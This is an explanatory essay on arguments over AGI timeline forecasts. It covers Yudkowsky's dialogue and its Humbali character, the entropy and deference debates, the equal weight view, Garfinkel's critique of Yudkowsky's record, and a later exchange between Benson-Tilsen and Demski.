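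Dalrymple thinks Humbali makes two opposite mistakes. At first he treats a base measure (equal weight for every year) as a reasonable prior. When the 50,000-year example shows that it isn't, he treats the prior he got from the people around him as a base measure, and calls anyone who departs from it overconfident. Dalrymple considers the second mistake less honest, because it sounds objective but has no basis. He also thinks it has a better chance of being made coherent. A community could agree to measure confidence by distance from its typical opinion and penalize people for straying from it, perhaps through betting. That would be a rule about when to risk disagreeing, but it wouldn't show that the typical opinion is the most uncertain one.

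### More entropy and an earlier date

Even with equal weight for every year, more entropy doesn't have to mean a later median. One reader of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* pointed out that someone could move probability from the biological forecast's peak around 2050 to the next few years, where that forecast has little. The new forecast would have an earlier median and higher entropy, and would look less confident to most people.

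There was plenty of room to do this. Cotra's 10% by 2031 comes to less than 1% a year, while the 40% she gave to the next 21 years comes to almost 2% a year. A simplified forecast with the same kind of hump shows the effect:

| Decade | Humped forecast | Even forecast | Long-tailed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2030 | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| 2031–2040 | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| 2041–2050 | 30% | 20% | 30% |
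| 2051–2060 | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| 2061–2070 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 2071–2100 | 0% | 0% | 10% per decade |
| **Entropy (nats)** | 1.48 | 1.61 | 1.95 |
| **Median** | end of 2050 | end of 2045 | end of 2050 |

Flattening the hump in the distribution raises the entropy and moves the median five years earlier. Stretching out the later half raises the entropy much more but doesn't change the median.

Humbali's intuition is partly right. Someone who puts nearly all their probability on AGI arriving in the next two or three years has little room to spread it earlier, because AGI can't arrive in the past. If they become less certain about the date, they have to move probability mostly to later years, which usually makes their median later. The effect is much weaker for someone whose median is decades away.

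### What readers answered

In the comments, Adele Lopez gave the shortest reply to Yudkowsky's exercise, which was that the uncertainty must already be "priced in". A probability distribution shows how unsure someone is. If Eliezer has thought about the ways he could be wrong and spread out his forecast accordingly, then "you might be wrong" gives him no new information, and his forecast, including its median, should not move. Ben Pace, another reader, said much the same about Humbali's question "what if you're wrong?"

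Rafael Harth agreed and then asked what should happen if Eliezer did learn something, such as that one step in his reasoning was mistaken. In that case he should go back towards what he believed before he took the step. That is his prior, and it needn't have high entropy. Harth's example is a world in which everybody starts out believing that AGI is five years away. Somebody there who had argued their way to a later date, and then found a hole in the argument, should move *earlier*. He also notes that a forecast spread evenly over the next 10,000 years has enormous entropy and still makes a ludicrously confident prediction. (It gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving in the next century.)

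Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, gave the most detailed answer. He sorted the ways a careful reasoner could go wrong into three:

- **They misread the evidence.** They should undo whatever they concluded from it. This often makes them less certain, but not always. Somebody who thought they had seen an object fall upwards, and then realized they hadn't, goes back to being very sure that things fall down.
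- **They got the calculation wrong.** The correction depends on which way the error went. If they know they tend to overestimate something, they should lower the estimate, and making all their probabilities more equal would only throw away what they had learned.
- **They never thought of the right explanation.** Soares considers this by far the most common mistake. They can't list the possibilities they missed, but they may be able to say what most of those possibilities would have in common.

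Soares does recommend wider ranges for the last kind of mistake, because reality is full of surprises, but he objects to widening a range just to look modest. He adds that a reasoner with no evidence should favor simple explanations, because one who treated everything as equally likely could never learn from experience.

Soares is clearer about what doubt shouldn't do than about how to arrive at a date. "Favor simple explanations" doesn't determine a year any more than "maximize entropy" does. Soares also believes that the possibilities people have missed will mostly make the biological estimates irrelevant and bring AGI closer. He may well be right, but that is Yudkowsky's view of AI, and someone who doesn't share it could accept everything Soares says about errors and still expect the surprises to delay AGI.

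### When the model itself might be wrong

The reply that a forecast already accounts for doubt works only if it does so correctly. Many forecasts come from a single model, and their spread reflects uncertainty about the model's inputs but not the chance that the model is the wrong one. Humbali comes close to this point, the part of his argument most worth keeping, when he complains that Eliezer's range of dates doesn't count as humility because Eliezer is still completely sure of his "entire probability distribution".

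The ordinary way to deal with it is to mix in an alternative. Suppose a model gives an exponential forecast with a median of ten years, and its owner thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is wrong and that a forecast with a median of 30 years would be right instead. The chance that AGI hasn't arrived after t years is then

0.8 × 2^(−t/10) + 0.2 × 2^(−t/30)

and it falls to one half at about 12 years. So doubt has moved the median later, as Humbali said it would. But if the alternative has a median of five years, the same 20% of doubt moves the median *earlier*, to about 8.6 years. It also lowers the entropy (with every year counting equally) from 3.67 nats to 3.56. A person can therefore take seriously the chance that their model is wrong and end up with a narrower forecast than they started with.

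The size of the change is limited too. Doubt of 20% moves the median from ten years to a little over 14 if the alternative is that AGI will never arrive, and to about 6.8 years if the alternative is that it will arrive tomorrow. Admitting they could be wrong isn't enough to move someone's median from ten years to 30. Even if the alternative is that AGI will never arrive, they need to give their own model about a 43% chance of being wrong.

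The effect of doubt on a forecast therefore depends on which alternative a person mixes in and how much weight it gets, and both choices need their own arguments. Humbali would choose the biological estimate, but whether that is the right choice depends on facts about AI and brains. Cotra's forecast shows that an allowance for error can move a forecast in the wrong direction. The 10% she set aside in case her anchors were wrong could only make the predicted date of AGI later, but her largest error, on algorithmic progress, had already made it too late.

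Doubt does lead Eliezer to move his own dates later. He tells Humbali that he shifts his timelines "a little further out" because he has noticed that events take longer than he expects when he guesses by eye. This is the direction Humbali wants, but Eliezer infers it from his own past mistakes. He says he didn't move towards 2050 in particular, and that reading OpenPhil's report didn't change his estimate.

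## Deferring to credible people, and whether Humbali is a straw man

Humbali's third argument is based on other people's opinions rather than on brains or entropy. Humbali asks whether Eliezer, even though OpenPhil's report didn't persuade him, shouldn't at least shift his view some way towards what other people think. Humbali reasons that since Eliezer admits he might be wrong and other people disagree with him, he has to shift a little unless he is infinitely arrogant.

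Eliezer asks which people he should defer to. If the reason is respect for persons, he says, he would have to poll everybody on Earth. Humbali, horrified, says he means himself, or the people he spends time with and whose unspoken pressure he feels, and he dismisses any other choice as special pleading. He calls these people "credible", meaning members of his own tribe with slightly higher status than his. Humbali says he has followed his own advice, but their opinions fell about evenly on both sides of his, so his median hardly moved. Eliezer's dates are much earlier than theirs, so Humbali says Eliezer has to move.

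People tend to spend time with those who agree with them, so moving towards one's friends' views usually means changing one's own very little. The rule would also move different people in opposite directions. Somebody whose friends all worked at MIRI in 2021 would probably have had to make their timelines *earlier*.

Eliezer has other answers in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He says that OpenPhil hasn't always existed, and that someone his age can think of many other groups to defer to. He doesn't regard Humbali as his epistemic peer (someone as well informed and as good at judging the question) and promises to tell him if that changes. Until then he will listen to arguments, but "your existence alone is not an argument unto me". Humbali isn't satisfied by the range around Eliezer's forecast or by his habit of pushing his dates later, because neither amounts to deferring to reasonable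 people.

### Does everyone have to move a little?

Humbali is wrong that anyone short of certainty has to move. Suppose somebody thinks AGI is 60% likely to arrive before 2040, and then hears a forecaster say it will come later. Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

new odds of "before" = old odds × P(forecaster says "later" if AGI comes before 2040) / P(forecaster says "later" if it doesn't)

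If the forecaster would say "later" 50% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second, the 60% falls to about 52%, while a starting estimate of 90% falls only to about 87%. Humbali is therefore right that the same evidence should usually move an unsure person further than a confident one. But if the forecaster would say "later" 70% of the time in both cases, the opinion carries no information, and nobody should change their estimate, however unsure they are.

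Yudkowsky thinks OpenPhil is in roughly that position, because he believes forecasters say "thirty years" whatever the evidence. He also has another reason not to change his mind, because somebody who already knows roughly what a report will say learns little from reading it. When the OpenPhil character says it didn't expect to persuade him, Eliezer answers that if he had predicted that its argument would change his mind, he would have changed it already.

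Still, Yudkowsky claims not to have moved "in the slightest", and a shift of exactly zero is hard to defend. Cotra shortened her own forecast in 2022 as AI improved, so it depended to some extent on the evidence. He could more easily have defended the claim that the right shift was too small to matter.

### The equal weight view

Philosophers have a more careful version of Humbali's demand, called the equal weight view, which Adam Elga and David Christensen defended in separate papers in 2007. In Christensen's example, two friends splitting a restaurant bill with others work out each person's share in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45, and they have been equally reliable in the past. Neither has any reason, apart from the disputed calculation itself, to think the other made the mistake, so each should consider the two answers about equally likely.

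Elga thought the view demands much less in messier disputes. People who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so each already thinks the other a poor judge of the subject and needn't treat them as a peer. AI timelines look like this kind of dispute, since Yudkowsky and Open Philanthropy also disagreed about whether deep learning would keep working and how quickly algorithms improve. Someone who accepts Elga's version of the view could therefore let both Yudkowsky and Open Philanthropy keep their estimates.

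Gregory Lewis, who worked on biological risks, went further in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He thinks that on almost any question, people should give their own opinion no more weight than a peer's. He imagines two equally good judges of trees who have told each other everything they know. Adam thinks a tree is 80% likely to be an oak, and Beatrice thinks 40%. An outsider who knew only this would say 60%. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should say so too, because the right estimate can't depend on which of the two a person happens to be. Adam may feel that Beatrice hasn't grasped his best reasons, but Lewis replies that Adam's 80% already reflects those reasons, so using them again to resist the average would count them twice.

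He also appeals to the wisdom of crowds. If people's errors are independent, the average of ten guesses has about a third of the typical error of one guess, and the average of a hundred has a tenth. But if the errors of any two people have a correlation of 0.5, averaging infinitely many guesses removes only about 30% of the error.

Lewis knows this is a problem. If Beatrice moves to 60% and reports that figure, the next person to take an average will count Adam one and a half times. He therefore wants people to keep two numbers, one for how the question looks to them and one that allows for everybody else's opinion, and says the first is usually more helpful to publish. Humbali instead offers Eliezer an estimate he has already moved towards his friends', as if it were a separate piece of evidence.

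### Which of Yudkowsky's answers work against Lewis

The question "which people?" defeats Humbali, who can only point to his friends. It is less of a problem for Lewis, who chooses people for their knowledge and judgment, though he admits that the choice can be difficult. Someone in the early 1940s who wondered whether vastly more powerful explosives were coming would have needed some knowledge of the subject to see whom to ask. Experts on explosives would probably have said no, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. In 2021 the people one could have asked about AGI included machine learning researchers, professional forecasters, Open Philanthropy and MIRI. Where experts are divided, Lewis recommends having little confidence in any answer. That counts against Yudkowsky's confidence, but it doesn't favor 2050 either.

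The line that Humbali's existence is not an argument doesn't answer Lewis, who treats a competent person's opinion as a summary of their evidence. Yudkowsky relies on such summaries himself when he trusts the market price of a large stock. OpenPhil being new also makes no difference, because a new organization can still know something.

Yudkowsky's strongest reply is that these people aren't his peers. Eliezer says that even his "complete-idiot sixteen-year-old self" noticed that AGI would be a big deal, many years before most of the people who now argue with him. This is at least the right kind of evidence, because it concerns his record and not the forecast in dispute. Lewis would ask for more, since he thinks a critic must both find fault with the experts and show that he is better than they are. He is especially suspicious of stories that leave their author with no peers at all. In his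 experience, even people with a reputation for being right against the majority are wrong more often than not.

Most of the philosophers and clever friends Lewis would defer to reject modesty as strong as his, so by his own rule he should give it up. He admits this and offers a solution he calls inelegant, which is to be modest about everything except modesty. But if Lewis may trust his own reasoning on a question he has thought about unusually hard, he needs to explain why Yudkowsky may not do the same.

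### Yudkowsky's own record

If Yudkowsky's record is his reason for not deferring, the rest of the record matters too. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, collected some of the worst parts. Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, wrote after Yudkowsky had begun to say that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. He argued that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky about this more than to anybody else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. His examples include:

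- In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, with human extinction as the default result.
- In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers with little computing power writing an AI that would improve itself and soon take over. He thought it at least plausible that economic output could then grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in not much more than a week.

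Garfinkel thinks the huge amounts of computation and data behind recent AI fit Hanson's side of that debate better.

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. After a long discussion, he also conceded that he hadn't properly weighed these mistakes against Yudkowsky's early insights, which left his main claim poorly supported. But he still saw a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He added that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't always the best judge of whether it is true. The first person to take the lab-leak theory of Covid seriously, for example, may not be the most reliable one to ask about it now. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's story about being sixteen, because seeing early that AGI would matter is different from knowing when it will come.

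Garfinkel was less fair in saying that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken his misses into account. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, published six months earlier, devotes a scene to Yudkowsky's failed 1999 forecast. Eliezer also says that AlphaGo and GPT-3 surprised him because he had forgotten that his claims against Hanson were only lower bounds. But he then jokes that he has fixed all his past mistakes, so they no longer count against him, and OpenPhil answers "Uh huh."

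The dated predictions on Garfinkel's list were all too early. That is a reason for Yudkowsky to move his dates later, as he says he does, but not to move them to 2050, because his errors aren't evidence of whether OpenPhil's number is right.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied to Garfinkel that anyone who says new things will have a mixed record, and that people who look better have mostly avoided making big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but thought people should correct for that and then give the corrected view a lot of weight. His reason was that deference is mainly useful for finding out which ideas to take seriously. He also warned that if people publish opinions they have already adjusted to account for what others think, readers will end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring.

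Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, objected that exact probabilities matter a great deal to anyone making decisions now. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, work to prevent extinction from engineered diseases is worth 10,000 times less than it would be without that risk. If the figure is below 50%, the work loses less than half its value. Ngo answered that people shouldn't adopt single numbers from someone whose other beliefs they reject. He would work out what each worldview implies people should do, then find a compromise. Shah found that reasonable but pointed out that somebody still has to choose the weights, and that cutting a worldview's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the resources.

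Ngo's proposal is much better than Humbali's. A funder could put some money into plans for AGI in the 2030s and some into plans for the 2050s without anyone pretending to believe that AGI will arrive in 2045. But this is advice for dividing up resources, and it doesn't settle what Yudkowsky himself should believe.

### The complaint that Humbali is a straw man

Many readers of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* thought Yudkowsky had made his opponent too easy to beat. Kaj Sotala wrote that much of the dialogue's force comes from "an intentionally stupid character who can be condescended to", and that this lets Yudkowsky slip in a conclusion that would otherwise look much weaker. Matthew Barnett enjoyed the writing but felt he was watching someone demolish a straw man who shared Barnett's own views. He compared the dialogue to an attack on rationalists in which the rationalist keeps insisting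 that nobody should have emotions.

Lukas Finnveden had a similar complaint about the OpenPhil character. He expected that a real Open Philanthropy in 2006 would have treated the evolution estimate as a soft upper limit, and that the current organization understood why the estimate was predictably too high.

Others objected mainly to the tone. Alex Turner (TurnTrout) found good arguments in the dialogue but called parts of it rude. Jotto999 said he skips writing like this because he feels the author is manipulating him into thinking the author is hypercompetent. But Rafael Harth found that the tone made the dialogue more entertaining and so easier to read.

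Aryeh Englander struggled to finish the dialogue because of its condescension, and said it made him doubt Yudkowsky. He thought it unlikely that so many careful people were making such stupid mistakes, and more likely that Yudkowsky was misrepresenting them, which would be a reason to trust his other arguments less. Englander said he was only describing his reaction and wouldn't actually defend this reasoning.

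Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, tentatively suggested that readers might dislike conflict, identify with the people under attack, or resent somebody claiming more status than they think he deserves. He asked Englander whether this was right. It may well explain some of the annoyance, but annoyed readers can still be right that Humbali is a straw man.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the condescension. He thinks Yudkowsky is trying to teach a way of thinking that nobody has managed to state briefly, so readers have to learn it from examples, and hiding his contempt would remove a clue to how he thinks. This would justify showing contempt for an argument but not choosing a weak form of it, since readers would then learn to recognize only bad opponents.

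Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, made the more useful point that Humbali and OpenPhil make different mistakes. Humbali keeps attacking Eliezer's confidence, while OpenPhil defends a forecasting method it thinks works if used carefully. So Eliezer's objections to the biological estimates don't depend on whether Humbali is a straw man. But Shimi called Humbali "the strawman character" in another comment, and in a later review he said the dialogue insults people needlessly, though he thought its main points were right.

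Yudkowsky anticipated the charge that Humbali is a straw man. In the 1988 scene, a "modern person" interrupts to ask whether anybody would really argue that a computer might have to simulate every neurotransmitter, and Moravec and Eliezer shout together, "YES THEY WOULD." But Yudkowsky wrote both characters, so their agreement isn't independent evidence, and it concerns the neurotransmitter argument, not deference. His better evidence is the one effective altruist he mentions at the end. In the comments, he says that meeting this person inspired the dialogue more than his recent debates with Christiano and Cotra did.

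### Whether anybody argues like this

A better example comes from the comments, where Eli Tyre told Englander that his reaction was exactly the kind of reasoning the dialogue was written to discourage, and that he would do better to look at the arguments themselves. Englander then defended modesty in earnest. He agreed that studying the arguments gives a deeper understanding, but saw no reason to expect to judge them more accurately than Yudkowsky and his opponents, who had read everything he had and still disagreed. Yudkowsky also claimed to have reasons he couldn't put into words. Nobody else can check those, so a reader has to estimate how likely they are to be good.

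Englander's argument is much stronger than Humbali's, and Yudkowsky's replies to Humbali don't answer it, because Englander is a bystander choosing between experts, not an expert being told to change his mind. Dalrymple, who rebutted Humbali's entropy argument, conceded in the same comments that someone with no idea how AGI might come about would do well to start from OpenPhil's forecast.

Karnofsky, replying for Open Philanthropy, also took the character seriously. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he guessed that Yudkowsky was largely reacting to "Humbali" types who wanted him to abandon his own detailed views. He sympathized, since he doesn't think Cotra's report can be used that way. His guess doesn't show how common such people are, but his reply does show that the organization Humbali thinks he is defending disagrees with him.

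Karnofsky also describes a habit a little like Humbali's. He says that he and Cotra tend to push their forecasts later for "generic 'burden of proof' reasons", and that they would have given a later date than Moravec even in 1990. His case against short timelines would rest mostly on that burden and the lack of strong arguments for them. Humbali likewise recommends moving a date later because of unspecific doubt. Karnofsky's version is more reasonable because he starts from the view that huge changes need strong evidence, and he doesn't claim that the mathematics of uncertainty requires the adjustment.

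So the parts of Humbali exist in milder, more sensible forms, but nobody has produced a real person who combines them and picks his experts by how much they intimidate him. Yudkowsky's point about entropy holds up without Humbali, since readers reached it by themselves with ordinary probability theory. Sotala's complaint does much more damage to the part about deference, where Eliezer refuses to change his view at all and looks sensible mostly because the person asking him to is ridiculous.

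### An argument for wider timelines

People can ask a confident forecaster to be less sure without appealing to humility. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues against Abram Demski, who gave about a 50% chance that an AI capable of rapidly improving itself would arrive by 2029. Both have worked on the theory of AI alignment. Benson-Tilsen thinks people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe focus too much on plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years.

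He takes the other side to be arguing that because AI keeps succeeding at new tasks, current research will soon produce systems that succeed at truly original ones, and he asks what justifies that step. He thinks a powerful mind needs many ideas about algorithms, which evolution found through an enormous search and people mostly haven't found yet. The models of the time did badly on truly novel problems and needed far more data than a human does. They knew more than any person, but could do much less with that knowledge than a person who had it could.

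Demski's first reply was that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that the models learn mostly from text written by humans, so stopping there would be quite natural. Demski agreed that this defeated his argument as stated. His better argument was that developers had already found ways past that limit. They had trained models on human judgments of which answers are better, and then on problems whose answers a computer can check. He also cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers got models to about GPT-2's level using roughly as much language as a human learns from.

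Another participant, Mateusz, compared this to whack-a-mole. Demski could suggest a fix for each weakness that Benson-Tilsen named, but he should expect other weaknesses that nobody had thought of. Of the objections in the exchange, this is the closest to Humbali's "what if you're wrong?", but it is better because it includes a reason why the unknown problems should cause delay. Demski replied that researchers who fail to improve an AI can try again, so they don't need to foresee every problem. They only need to keep improving the abilities that speed up AI research, and AI could then help with the rest.

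Demski also admits that his forecast has depended heavily on whom he talked to last. He would expect superintelligence to be decades away after talking to Benson-Tilsen, and within ten years after talking to Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the *AI 2027* scenario. He had been moving towards the views of credible people, much as Humbali advises, and his forecast kept changing as a result. Benson-Tilsen advised him to "argue or update", and Demski wrote out his reasons to see whether he could defend his view this time.
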